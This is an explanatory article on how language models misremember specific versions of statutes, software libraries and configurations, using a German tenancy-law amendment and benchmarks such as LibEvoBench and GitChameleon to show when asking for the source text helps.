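# When language models should ask for the source instead of answering from memory about a specific version of code, law or configuration

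## What a versioned artifact is and why memory of it goes wrong

A large language model generates text using what it learned from a very large body of documents, so it can answer many questions without looking anything up. Some of those questions concern texts that people keep revising, such as software libraries, statutes, rulebooks and configuration files. The right answer then depends on which revision the user has to work with, and a model answering from memory may give an answer that fits a different one. The model can instead get the exact text first, either by searching for it or by asking the user to supply it.

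*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested language models on questions about German statutes, and one question from tenancy law illustrates most of the problem. On 10 February 2025, a tenant receives an ordinary notice of termination from his landlord. He cannot find another flat, so on 20 February he emails the landlord to object and explain why moving out would be a hardship. The landlord rejects the objection because it was not a letter signed by hand. The question is whether the objection was valid.

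The right to object comes from section 574 of the German Civil Code. A tenant may demand that the lease continue if ending it would be a hardship that the landlord's interests do not justify, and a lack of affordable replacement housing counts as hardship. Section 574b governs the form of the objection. The Federal Ministry of Justice provides an English translation of an older version of the Code, in which the tenant has to object "in writing". Written form in German law means a handwritten signature, which an ordinary email does not have, so the landlord wins under that wording.

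In autumn 2024 the legislature changed one word in the first sentence of section 574b. Article 14 of the Fourth Bureaucracy Relief Act, in the text on file at the Bundestag, the federal parliament, replaces "schriftlich" (in writing) with "in Textform" (in text form). Text form needs only a legible declaration on a durable medium that names the person making it, so an email is enough. The Bundesgesetzblatt, the official gazette, published the act as *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2024) on 29 October 2024. Most of the act, including this change, took effect on 1 January 2025, the first day of the next quarter, and the legal publisher Haufe gives the same date in its commentary. The tenant emailed his objection seven weeks after the change took effect, so it was valid.

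A model that remembers the older wording will explain the hardship rule correctly, cite the right section and define written form accurately, but wrongly conclude that the tenant's email was worthless. Under the notice periods in section 573c, which the act did not change, a notice of 10 February ends a tenancy of less than five years at the end of May at the earliest. The tenant must object at least two months before the tenancy ends, so if it ends in May, his deadline is the end of March. If he asks the model in February, the wrong answer does little harm, because he can still post a signed letter. If he asks in April, he may conclude that he has lost his right to stay and prepare to move out.

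### The terms

A *versioned artifact* is a text or system that exists in several dated or numbered versions, so the correct answer to a question about it depends on the version. Examples include the Civil Code, a programming library and a server's configuration file. The *source* is the authoritative text of the version in question, such as the statute in force on the relevant date, the documentation for that release or the configuration file as it stood at the time.

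*Parametric memory* is what a model can recall from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Context* is the text the model can read when it answers, including documents the user pastes in and results from tools. *Retrieval* means searching for documents and adding them to the context before the model answers. If the tenant had pasted in section 574b as it stood in February 2025, or a search tool had found that version, the model could have read the decisive words in its context instead of relying on parametric memory.

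*Abstention* is a statement by the model that it lacks the knowledge to answer, given in place of an answer. It is honest but, on its own, not much use to the tenant. A *source request* is an abstention that also names the missing text and asks the user for it, here the wording of section 574b(1) as in force on 20 February 2025. Advice to consult a lawyer and general requests for more detail do not qualify, because they do not tell the tenant what text to find. A *needless request* asks for a source when the model already had the text or would have answered correctly anyway.

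### Four reasons why memory fails

The most pervasive reason is that training blends versions. The training set contains code, manuals and forum answers from many years of a library's life. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) point out in *LibEvoBench*, a benchmark built on successive releases of Python libraries, that training compresses this mixture into one set of weights with no explicit mechanism for keeping the releases apart. For example, the function `torch.load` in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, reads a saved model from disk. Its `weights_only` setting determines whether it will rebuild arbitrary Python objects from the file, which can run hostile code, or only tensors and other plain data. The restriction was off by default up to release 2.5 and has been on since release 2.6, but years of tutorials predate the change. A model that describes the old default to someone using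 release 2.6 has produced an *anachronism*, an answer that is right for another version of the same artifact but wrong for the one the user asked about.

Sometimes the change came too late to be in the model's training data. Developers publish a model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which its training data holds little or nothing. The overview page of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a "reliable" cutoff for each model it compares, meaning the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. This is February 2025 for the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and June 2026 for Fable 5.1. The tenancy case began as a cutoff problem. The Bundestag passed the amendment on 26 September 2024, so training data that ended that summer could at most have covered a proposal.

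A model's published cutoff is only a rough guide to which version of a document it knows. *Dated Data* (2024) compared reported cutoffs with the versions of documents that models knew best and found large gaps, particularly in newer models. This is partly because web crawls pick up old copies of pages along with new ones, and partly because duplicates are imperfectly removed from training data. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found several models with more than one partial cutoff, possibly one for each stage of training. It also notes that a model may state too early a cutoff and still make up events from well after its data ends. So asking a model for its cutoff does not settle whether it knows about a given amendment.

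Old wording also keeps circulating after the law has changed. A February 2025 lecture on the website of the German tenants' association (Deutscher Mieterbund, 2025) still describes written form as the rule "currently" in force and text form as the rule to come. That was accurate before the amendment, and the lecture even gives the date of the Bundestag's vote. But readers can't interpret "currently" without knowing when it was written, and a model trained on thousands of such pages may learn the sentence without its date.

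The newest models have very probably read the new tenancy rule. Anthropic lists a June 2026 cutoff for Claude Fable 5.2, nearly a year and a half after text form came in. But such a model has also read more than twenty years of commentary, sample letters and court decisions based on the old rule, so if it makes errors, they now come from mixing the two. The law may also change again. In November 2026 the Walsroder Zeitung's *Neues Mietrecht geplant* reported on a further draft reform of tenancy law from Justice Minister Stefanie Hubig, on which the governing coalition had not yet agreed.

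Other texts are in no training set because they are private. Suppose a member of a small housing cooperative asks whether she can resign by email. The Fourth Bureaucracy Relief Act allows members to resign in text form, but it also lets each cooperative require written form in its articles. The answer therefore depends on articles that may have circulated only among a few dozen households. A model can recall what such articles usually contain and construct a plausible clause, but it would be guessing what this cooperative's articles say. A web search won't find them if nobody has put them online, whereas the member probably has a copy. Asking the user makes more obvious sense here than in the other three situations.

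The last reason is that the question may not identify a version. Claude models have an "effort" setting that governs how much thinking goes into a response, and developers who leave it out of their configuration get the default. Anthropic's comparison of its models lists that default as high for Claude Opus 5, while its current line-up lists it as medium for Claude Opus 5.5. A developer who asks what effort level "Opus" uses by default could therefore be given either answer correctly. Even a model that remembered both pages perfectly could not tell which one applies, because that depends on the developer's own setup. The model can ask which version is in use, or ask for the configuration file, which should name the version and will also show whether someone has overridden the default.

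In law, even a date does not always identify which version of a rule applies. When the Fourth Bureaucracy Relief Act relaxed the form requirement for long commercial leases, it kept the old rule for existing leases for another year, unless the parties amended the lease in the meantime. Both versions of the rule therefore applied through 2025. Someone who asked about "the current law" on commercial leases in June 2025 would have needed to say when the parties entered into the lease and whether they had since amended it.

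Real questions often combine these causes. A company may run an old release of a library, which the model's memory blends with later releases, under a private configuration, and an employee may mention neither the release nor the configuration. The causes are still worth separating because their remedies differ. A search tool can find a public text that changed after the cutoff, but not a private file. If the version is unspecified, the model has to ask which one the user means before searching.

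### Why the errors are hard to see

Most of a wrong-version answer is right. In the tenancy case, the model gets the section number, the hardship ground and the two-month deadline right. It is also right that written form matters in German tenancy law, since section 568, which the act did not change, requires it for the landlord's notice of termination. But the model misses that the tenant's objection no longer needs a signature. A reader who only confirms that section 574b exists and deals with the form of objections won't catch the error, and neither would a lawyer who last read the section in 2024.

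The parts that change between versions are small, and they tend to be the parts people act on. The same act, as published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, also cuts the retention period for invoices from ten years to eight and raises the tax threshold above which a business must file its advance VAT returns monthly from 7,500 euros to 9,000. The size of an edit doesn't show how important it is. The single-word change in section 574b reverses the outcome of a dispute, but the act also adds a missing "n" to "Konossemente" (bills of lading) in the Commercial Code, which changes nobody's rights. To build their test questions, Prior and colleagues set aside such editorial corrections and counted a change as substantive if it altered rights or obligations, requirements, deadlines, thresholds, percentages, amounts or jurisdiction.

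Cipollone and colleagues list argument names, default values and argument order as the aspects of a library function that change most often. A call to a function that no longer exists will crash, which reveals the mistake. But a model that has missed a change falls back on familiar functions, and if these still exist in the user's release, the code passes automatic checks. Coding agents (models that can open files and run commands) can read the installed library's documentation, but they do so only when they recognise a gap in what they know, and working code from the wrong release gives them no sign of one. A mistake about the law causes no crash, and the user may first learn of it from the other side's lawyer.

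### What memory serves well

A model doesn't need to ask for a source every time a statute or a library comes up. It can explain from memory what PyTorch is for, or that German law gives tenants some protection against termination in cases of hardship, because the answer is the same in every version anyone is likely to be using. It can also answer from memory about details that happen not to change. Cipollone and colleagues call a function *stable* if its signature (its name together with its arguments and their defaults) stays identical across all the releases they track, and *evolving* if the function appears, disappears or changes. Evolving functions made up between 33 and 71 per cent of the total in the three libraries they studied, so even in the library with the highest share, more than a quarter of the functions kept the same signature in every release.

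A workable test is whether two versions of the text could give different answers to the question. The result depends more on how detailed the question is than on its subject. A model can usually answer broad questions from memory, but there are exceptions. The Fourth Bureaucracy Relief Act repealed the law on hard-coal subsidies outright, so even a general account of what that law "does" is now out of date. Many ordinary questions have a broad part and a detailed part. If a tenant asks whether and how he can object to a termination, a model can answer the "whether" from memory, but for the "how" it needs the wording of section 574b in force on the day he objects.

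## How models mix up versions of software libraries

Models mix up releases of a library partly because code files rarely mention which release the programmer had installed. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *VersiCode* that this information tends to be in a separate configuration file. In Python projects this is often `requirements.txt`, which lists the libraries a project needs and can pin each one to an exact release. The training data therefore includes calls written in 2016 and calls written in 2023 with little in the surrounding lines to tell them apart, and the model learns which call usually appears in code of that kind.

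The usual way to call a function may be wrong for a particular release. Seaborn, a library for drawing charts, used to control the smoothing of a violin plot with the parameter `bw`. By release 0.13.0, its developers had deprecated `bw` (advised against using it) in favour of `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025), in *GitChameleon 2.0*, asked GPT-4o mini for a violin plot under release 0.13.0 with a bandwidth of 1.5, and it wrote the outdated `bw=1.5`.

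The mixture also leans towards older versions. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because older code makes up most of the training data, and because libraries tend to keep old calls working for a while, so developers go on writing them after a replacement exists. What a model learns about a library is therefore something like an average, weighted by how much people have written for each release, and it may not match any actual release.

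### The first benchmarks

*VersiCode* drew on more than 300 Python libraries and over 2,000 releases from nine years. The researchers took snippets written for a known release, hid part of the code and had models fill it in, with or without the release number in the prompt. A model that kept releases apart should have done better with the number, but GPT-4o barely did. When it could see the snippet's import lines and had to supply a single missing name, 71.15 per cent of its answers passed the tests with the number and 71.01 per cent without it. When the import lines were missing too, it scored 52.80 per cent with the number and 49.72 per cent without it. The number made no consistent difference on longer blocks of code. Accuracy also fell as the releases got newer, from 2015 to 2023. Wu and colleagues proposed labelling training code with its version to help models tell releases apart.

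Much of *VersiCode* compared the text of a model's code with a reference answer, which can reject working code and accept broken code. In *GitChameleon*, Islah, Gehring and colleagues (2024) ran the models' code instead. They wrote 116 problems from the changelogs of 11 libraries. One is based on the deprecation of `np.alltrue` in favour of `np.all`, listed in the changelog for NumPy 1.25.0. Given ten attempts at each problem, GPT-4o solved 39.9 per cent. Adding the relevant function's documentation to the prompt did not consistently improve results, and it made them worse for some models and libraries.

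Neither benchmark could measure how many of the failures came from mixing up versions. A model might fail a PyTorch problem because it mixed up two releases or because it was weak at PyTorch. Separating these causes requires a comparison group of functions that never changed.

### LibEvoBench

Cipollone and colleagues built that comparison into *LibEvoBench* (June 2026). They chose PyTorch and two libraries for numerical and scientific computing, NumPy and SciPy, after reading roughly 70,000 `requirements.txt` files to see what developers depend on. For each library they took the ten releases that projects pinned most often. Their tools failed on one old SciPy release, leaving 29 in total. The benchmark therefore tests versions that people use, many of which were several years old.

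The team installed every release, listed its functions and checked the list against the official documentation. This produced a record of which functions existed in which release, and with which parameters. From the record they derived the split between stable and evolving functions described earlier. They then wrote nearly 125,000 test items, divided among three tasks:

- *Calling.* The model sees real code from a public project that pins a known release, with one call blanked out, and fills in the call.
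- *Identification.* The model sees a description of a function and the part of the library it belongs to, and gives the function's name.
- *Signature recall.* The model sees a function's name and a release number, and writes out the full signature from memory.

The calling task comes in four forms. The first shows only the code. The second adds a description of the missing function, and the third adds a comment stating the release. The fourth gives the function's name and the release, and the model must supply the arguments.

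The description is only the opening prose of the function's documentation entry, cut to at most 600 characters. The researchers replaced the function's name with a placeholder and removed its signature and any mention of versions. For SciPy's `ifht`, the model gets a statement that the function computes the inverse fast Hankel transform, plus a sentence or two on what that means. The description explains what the function does but gives no systematic information about its arguments.

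### The gap between stable and evolving functions

Cipollone and colleagues tested thirteen models: five from OpenAI (GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5), three from Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash), two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.6) and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. In the main runs, the models answered without extended reasoning or tools. The table shows the best model from each developer, plus GPT-5.5 because it nearly tied with GPT-5.4. The scores are accuracy averaged over all three tasks. The last column shows the share of parameters that came from the wrong release when models wrote out signatures that had changed.

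| Model | Stable functions | Evolving functions | Gap | Wrong-release parameters (PyTorch / NumPy / SciPy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 | 6.4% / 5.1% / 3.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 | 6.3% / 4.0% / 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 | 6.8% / 4.6% / 5.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 | 9.5% / 5.4% / 6.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 | 10.8% / 6.7% / 9.1% |

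The gap averaged six points but varied widely. GPT-5.5 filled in blanked-out PyTorch calls almost equally well for both groups, scoring 90.4 per cent on stable functions and 89.0 on evolving ones. When it had to recall SciPy signatures, it scored 99.0 per cent on stable functions and 80.1 on evolving ones. It was good at choosing a function but much less reliable at recalling the exact form that function took in a given release.

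To rank the models, the researchers took the harmonic mean of the stable score S and the evolving score E for each release, 2SE/(S + E), which is low if either score is low. They then subtracted half the standard deviation of E across releases and half the rate of wrong-release answers. GPT-5.4 came first with 86.0. GPT-5.5 came second with 85.1, mainly because its accuracy varied more from one release to the next.

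Models score almost the same on stable and evolving functions in the oldest releases, but the gap widens towards the newest. The knowledge cutoff alone doesn't explain this, because GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 show the same pattern even though their cutoffs are later than every release in the benchmark. For models whose cutoff fell partway through the releases, accuracy on evolving functions dropped by 4.8 points across releases from before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it, while accuracy on stable functions stayed flat throughout. Cipollone and colleagues conclude that the gap depends on how much code people had written for a release by the time of training.

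Some of the gap would probably exist even if the model never confused two releases. Evolving functions include recent additions, which the model may know less well because they have had less time to appear in code than older functions. The benchmark doesn't match the two groups for popularity, so its results don't show how much of the gap comes from this unfamiliarity.

Larger models did better overall, but the three sizes of Qwen3.5 lost accuracy at nearly the same rate from old releases to new. The gap also appeared in a smaller test of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on three other libraries (Django, Transformers and aiohttp).

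### What the description and the version number did

Adding the description to the calling task raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points across the models. Cipollone and colleagues present this as the benefit of documentation, but the result is easy to overinterpret. Several functions could often fit the incomplete code, and the description shows which one the developer wanted. The experiment did not test whether giving the model the function signature for release 2.3 would help.

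Adding the release number to the description changed some of the models' answers but did not measurably improve their overall accuracy. GPT-4o had the same result in 2024, and it now holds for much stronger models and with far more data. This matters because stating the version is the first thing a careful user would try. The models seem to register that the question concerns a particular release but lack the separate facts about it.

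### Three kinds of error

Because the researchers had a complete record of each library, they could sort wrong answers automatically. They call an answer *invalid* if it names a function that exists in the requested release but isn't the one the code needs. An *unknown* answer names something that never appeared in any release they tracked. An *anachronistic* answer names something that exists in other releases but not the requested one.

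When models chose functions, nearly all their errors were invalid or unknown answers. GPT-5.5, filling in calls to evolving PyTorch functions with the release stated, was right 90.4 per cent of the time. Another 5.1 per cent of its answers were invalid, 3.7 per cent were unknown and only 0.4 per cent were anachronistic. The other models also gave few anachronistic names. Cipollone and colleagues warn against taking this as good news about version confusion, because an unsure model falls back on common functions, which exist in most releases. Its answer is then wrong for the task even though the function fits the version.

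Parameters show the confusion more clearly, because in signature recall the model has to list every one. The researchers report that generally 6 to 14 per cent of the parameters came from another release, though the strongest models did somewhat better, as the table shows. Between 7 and 42 per cent were unknown, but this overstates how many the models invented, since some functions accept parameters that their signatures don't list. The scoring compares only parameter names, so a model that lists the right names with an old default value still gets full marks. It would miss an error over the change to `torch.load` described earlier, where the parameter kept its name but its default flipped.

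In ordinary code the rate is much lower. When models filled in the parameters of a real call, only about 0.6 to 2.6 per cent of those they wrote came from another release. They mostly left out parameters that the original developer had included. The researchers interpret this as a kind of implicit hedging, in which the model writes only the parameters it is most confident about.

### What extended reasoning changed

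Current models usually get some time to reason before answering, so the researchers repeated the PyTorch tests with extended reasoning switched on for three models. Accuracy rose more for evolving functions than for stable ones, but the gap between them still widened towards newer releases at almost the same rate. For GPT-5.1, the gap grew from 7.5 points on the oldest release to 24.8 on the newest without reasoning, and from 5.2 to 21.7 with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it grew from 5.6 to 11.5 without reasoning, and from 4.7 to 10.9 with it.

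Reasoning also made the version number slightly more useful. On evolving functions, the number added 2.5 points for GPT-5.1, 2.8 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning, compared with 1.2, 1.6 and −0.1 without it. So a model can work out a little from knowing the release, perhaps by recalling roughly when a feature was added, but it can't work out a parameter name that training never linked to a release.

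### When the code has to run

*LibEvoBench* accepts only the function that the original developer used, although another might also have worked. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra and colleagues, July 2025) avoids this problem by running the code. It expands the first version to 328 problems from 26 libraries, each based on a documented change that breaks older code. The prompt states the release, the test environment has that exact release installed, and hidden tests check whether the solution works. The releases date from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models were probably trained on code for them.

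The best models solved about half of the benchmark's problems. OpenAI's o1 reached 51.2 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 50.0, GPT-4o 49.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 48.8 and GPT-4.1 48.5, with a margin of about 2.8 points on each, so the order means little. Asking models to reason step by step improved o3-mini's score but lowered o1's to 41.2 per cent. These models date from 2024 and early 2025. The failures include ordinary programming mistakes as well as version mistakes, and the benchmark has no matching set of problems on unchanged functions to separate the two.

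Documentation improved the models' scores. The researchers collected the relevant pages for every problem, 536 in all, and a search step added the three closest matches to the prompt. GPT-4.1 rose from 48.5 to 58.5 per cent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 48.8 to 56.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.0 to 56.7, but GPT-4o gained only three points. Even the best score with documentation, from Claude Sonnet 4, was only 59.4 per cent. The search found only about half of the relevant pages by the researchers' measure, so many prompts contained the wrong documentation. The gain might have been larger if the search had found the right page every time.

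It is not clear why documentation helped in 2025 when it had made no consistent difference in 2024. The models had improved, and the problems were different. In the first version of the benchmark, models did worst on changes that altered a function's behavior but kept its name and arguments, yet in the second they did best on these. Such problems were the rarest kind in both versions, so neither finding is very firm.

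Real projects pin many libraries at once, which adds another difficulty. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks that each specify releases for several libraries, covering 36 libraries and 202 releases in total. Small models solved under 1 per cent of the tasks when writing from scratch. GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V3 had moderate scores. Every model did better when it could adapt working code written for a different set of releases.

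### Results on later models

The newest models in *LibEvoBench* are GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both from the first half of 2026. GPT-5.1 scored 12.2 points lower on evolving functions than on stable ones, while the later GPT-5.4 scored only 5.6 points lower. Models released after those tested may have narrowed the gap further.

The nearest test on later models, *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026), measures whether coding agents can upgrade a library in 203 real projects where the upgrade breaks the code. It tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in several agent programs. The best combination, GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, completed 100 of the 203 upgrades. The agents could run code and read documentation, and they often failed because they fixed some of the affected files and missed others, which is a failure of thoroughness more than of memory.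 The result shows that version changes still cause trouble for capable models, but it doesn't measure how well those models remember individual releases.

*Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) addresses the original question more directly with VersionExec, a set of executable tasks that require code for an older release. VersionExec excludes every task where the generated solution passed under both the old and the new release. The remaining tasks are useful for comparing remedies, but their failure rate would exaggerate how often version mistakes occur in everyday work.

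### Wrong calls that still run

Models are fairly good at repairing version mistakes once something points them out. Misra and colleagues let models retry the problems they had failed after seeing the error from one visible test. GPT-4.1's score on the hidden tests rose from 48.5 to 63.4 per cent, a bigger gain than documentation had given it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 48.8 to 65.9 per cent. An error message like the one for the seaborn plot, which names the two replacement parameters, more or less contains the answer.

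The errors in *LibEvoBench* would often produce no error message. A familiar function that still exists in the pinned release will run, and if the model leaves out a parameter, the library fills in the default. Suppose a project pins PyTorch 2.5 and an agent writes `torch.load(path)` to read a file from a stranger, assuming the safe default from release 2.6 applies. The line is valid in both releases, but under 2.5 it may run hostile code hidden in the file. If the test file is harmless, the tests pass and the agent may not notice the mistake.

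Agents write hundreds of calls in a single file and can't check the documentation for all of them. In practice they check when something looks wrong, and a call written for the wrong version doesn't. Cipollone and colleagues argue that this is why memory still matters for models with tools. Human teams miss such errors too. Luo and colleagues cite a September 2026 report from Spotify about an automated library upgrade that passed the company's safety checks and then failed for users after deployment.

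In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a web-search tool and time to reason as it worked through all 16,444 PyTorch calling items. It never used the tool, even though every prompt included the release number. The prompt also included an instruction to output only the missing code, which may have discouraged searching, so the result probably exaggerates how rarely a model would look things up in normal use.

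## How models apply the wrong version of a statute or rule

In a software project, the relevant version of a library is the one installed. In law, the version that applies usually depends on when the events happened, which may be years before anyone asks about them. A model can therefore apply a rule that the legislature has since replaced, as when it tells the tenant that his objection needed a handwritten signature, or apply today's rule to facts that an older one governs.

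Prior and colleagues give an example of the second error from criminal procedure. On 3 March 2017, a police officer stops a driver who smells of alcohol and orders a blood sample. A judge is on duty, but the officer doesn't seek a court order because he believes he doesn't need one in traffic cases. At the time, section 81a of the German Code of Criminal Procedure required a judge's order unless waiting would have endangered the evidence, so the officer acted unlawfully. Since 24 August 2017, the section has let the police order blood samples themselves in drink-driving cases, so a model that applies the current text would wrongly conclude that he acted lawfully.

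Newer training data should reduce the error of applying the old rule after an amendment, because the data will include the amendment. It doesn't reduce the error of applying the new rule to a case the old one governs, and might make that error more common, since the new rule may become the one the model recalls most readily.

### How the German benchmark works

The benchmark of Prior and colleagues has 312 questions on six German statutes, covering civil, commercial, tax, building and criminal procedure law. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote 697 questions and answers from pairs of old and new versions of a provision. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer then rejected more than half, usually because the change was merely editorial, the answer contained a legal error, the question was really several questions, or both versions led to the same result. The questions that survived are of three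 types:

- *Post-cutoff amendment* (115 questions). The rule changed after November 2024, too late for the training data of the two models tested, ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The tenancy question is one of these.
- *Pre-amendment* (113 questions). An older version governs, as with the blood sample. The facts include a date, but nothing in the question warns that the law has changed.
- *Multi-provision pre-amendment* (84 questions). The answer needs several provisions, at least one of them in an older version. In one case, an auditor negligently approves false accounts on 10 March 2020 and the company loses 1.2 million euros. Today it could recover the whole sum, because the cap on the auditor's liability is 1.5 million. In March 2020 the cap was 1 million.

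The researchers used newer models for the last two types: ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

Each model answered in four settings. In the first, it had only its memory. In the second, it had web search, which the ChatGPT and Claude models could use or ignore, while a script gave DeepSeek search results whether it needed them or not. The other two settings used retrieval from a database of dated statute versions. The system used a text pattern to extract the date from the question, had the model name the statute, and discarded every version not in force on that date. One variant then fetched the provisions whose text most resembled the question. The other showed the model the statute's table of contents and let it choose which provisions to fetch.

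Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, scored every answer from 0 to 1 on four criteria: the outcome, the reasoning, the provisions cited and the version applied. A legal expert scored 192 of the answers independently, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.85. The results include mean scores, which give credit for partly correct answers, and shares of perfect scores, which count only answers that earned the full mark.

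### Answering without the text

In the memory-only setting, the prompt instructed models to rely solely on the legal texts provided and to return a fixed sentence if these were insufficient, but it included no texts. A model following these instructions literally would have refused every time. On the 115 post-cutoff questions, ChatGPT-5.1 never refused and Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 times.

Prior and colleagues conclude from the small number of refusals that the models rarely signalled uncertainty and mostly applied superseded provisions with confidence. The odd prompt makes this harder to judge, because Claude Sonnet 3.7's refusals may have been a response to the missing text rather than a sign of uncertainty about whether the law had changed. Still, both models answered most questions from memory despite an explicit instruction to refuse. The fixed refusal sentence also doesn't name the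 missing provision, so it counts as an abstention rather than a source request.

ChatGPT-5.1 reached a fully correct outcome on 40 per cent of these questions and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24 per cent, but neither gave fully correct reasoning on any of them. The outcome scores overstate the models' ability because many of the questions have only two possible answers, such as lawful or unlawful, and guessing would get about half of those right. Both models still scored below 50 per cent, which fits the way the researchers chose the questions. The old and new rules lead to different results, so a model that applies the old rule flawlessly will always reach the wrong outcome.

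When ChatGPT-5.1 got the outcome right, its reasons were still at least partly wrong. Suppose it told the tenant that his email was valid because a hardship objection needs no particular form. That answer would get full marks for the outcome, but the tenant might think a phone call would have been enough.

The mean scores for reasoning and for applying the right version were slightly better, at 0.18 to 0.21 for ChatGPT-5.1 and 0.08 to 0.11 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. ChatGPT-5.1 therefore earned some partial credit for reasoning, although none of its reasoning was fully correct.

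### What the right text changed

In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of answers with a fully correct outcome and the second is the percentage with fully correct reasoning.

| Questions | Model | Memory alone | Web search | Date filter, table of contents | Date filter, text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-cutoff | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40.0 / 0.0 | 47.0 / 3.5 | 83.5 / 46.1 | 83.5 / 49.6 |
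| Post-cutoff | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24.3 / 0.0 | 63.5 / 17.4 | 83.5 / 49.6 | 87.0 / 51.3 |
| Pre-amendment | ChatGPT-5.2 | 49.6 / 12.4 | 46.9 / 25.7 | 72.6 / 47.8 | 72.6 / 45.1 |
| Pre-amendment | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.4 / 3.5 | 63.7 / 41.6 | 81.4 / 48.7 | 78.8 / 53.1 |
| Pre-amendment | DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2 / 3.5 | 39.8 / 5.3 | 44.2 / 25.7 | 50.4 / 33.6 |
| Multi-provision | ChatGPT-5.2 | 42.9 / 4.8 | 39.3 / 8.3 | 61.9 / 28.6 | 57.1 / 17.9 |
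| Multi-provision | Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.2 / 0.0 | 64.3 / 32.1 | 78.6 / 36.9 | 73.8 / 28.6 |
| Multi-provision | DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.4 / 0.0 | 29.8 / 1.2 | 45.2 / 11.9 | 39.3 / 7.1 |

Date-filtered retrieval doubled ChatGPT-5.1's correct outcomes on the post-cutoff questions and more than tripled Claude Sonnet 3.7's. Mean scores rose to between 0.78 and 0.88 on all four criteria, but only about half of the answers had fully correct reasoning. The two retrieval methods did not differ significantly on these questions. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers removed the date filter for a subset of questions, so retrieving the right version seems to have mattered more than the search method.

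Some refusals remained with the filter on. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 25 of the 113 pre-amendment questions from memory but at most one when it had dated texts. ChatGPT-5.2 refused one of those questions from memory but 15 with the table-of-contents method and 11 with text similarity. On the 84 multi-provision questions, its refusals rose from three to 12 and 20 respectively. Some of these refusals may have been justified, since a search can easily miss one of several provisions that a case needs, but others may have been needless. The benchmark can't separate the two because it doesn't check whether the retrieved text contained the answer.

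Web search was less dependable. It helped Claude Opus 4.5 a great deal, but ChatGPT-5.2 reached slightly fewer correct outcomes with it than from memory. The researchers also split the historical questions by whether their facts came before or after 30 October 2014. With web search, questions about later facts scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher on average, and no other setting showed a statistically significant difference. Prior and colleagues suggest that search tools favour recent pages and so return the current wording even when the facts are old. They call their evidence for a recency bias in the models themselves mixed.

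The date filter had an advantage that real systems often lack, because every question stated its date in a form that a simple text pattern could find. A tenant who writes that his landlord "has just rejected my email" gives no such date, and a system would have to ask him for it before it could filter anything. (Other teams have built version-aware retrieval too, for amended regulations and for technical documentation, as Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, note.)

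### Old disputes under a new code

A much larger study, *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), found that models leaned strongly towards newer law even without web search. It used 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. China's Civil Code took effect on 1 January 2021 and replaced separate statutes on contract, property, marriage, inheritance and other subjects. Courts generally still apply the earlier statutes to events from before that date, so a 2023 judgment about a guarantee given in 2016 may rest on one of them. Half of the judgments cite the old statutes and half cite the Code.

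The models read the facts and the plaintiff's claims, without the court's reasoning, and listed the provisions that applied. Each model's score for a case was the number of provisions it named in the correct version, divided by the number of different provisions that it or the court named. If a court relied on two provisions, and a model named one correctly, the other in the wrong version and a third that was irrelevant, the model scored one third.

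All nine models in the main test scored above 0.70 on the new-law cases and below 0.25 on the old-law cases. Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning effort, scored 0.82 on the new-law cases and 0.014 on the old-law cases. Huang and colleagues call it an old-to-new error when the case needed an old statute and the model cited the Code. These made up 69 to 94 per cent of each model's errors, after weighting so that cases with many provisions did not dominate. New-to-old errors, where the model cited an old statute in a case under the Code, never exceeded 14 per cent. The remaining errors were provisions the model did not cite in any version.

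With programming libraries, models lean the opposite way, towards older releases, whose calls stay in use. A likely reason for the difference is that a new civil code replaces its predecessors on a single day, and almost everything written about current law afterwards cites it. On the German post-cutoff questions, the models erred towards the old rules because they had not seen the new ones.

The models in the Chinese study seem to know that it matters whether old or new law applies, but they often fail to raise the question themselves. Ignorance of the old law does not explain their results very well. When the researchers showed them 50 provisions and asked whether each came from the Code or an earlier statute, accuracy ranged from 88 to 100 per cent. Every model also scored above 80 per cent on 16 questions about the rules on which law applies when. Under one of these rules, if a contract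 began under the old law and continued under the new, the Code's rules on performance apply to a dispute about performance after the changeover. Both tests offered two options and drew attention to the choice between old and new law, whereas the case files did not.

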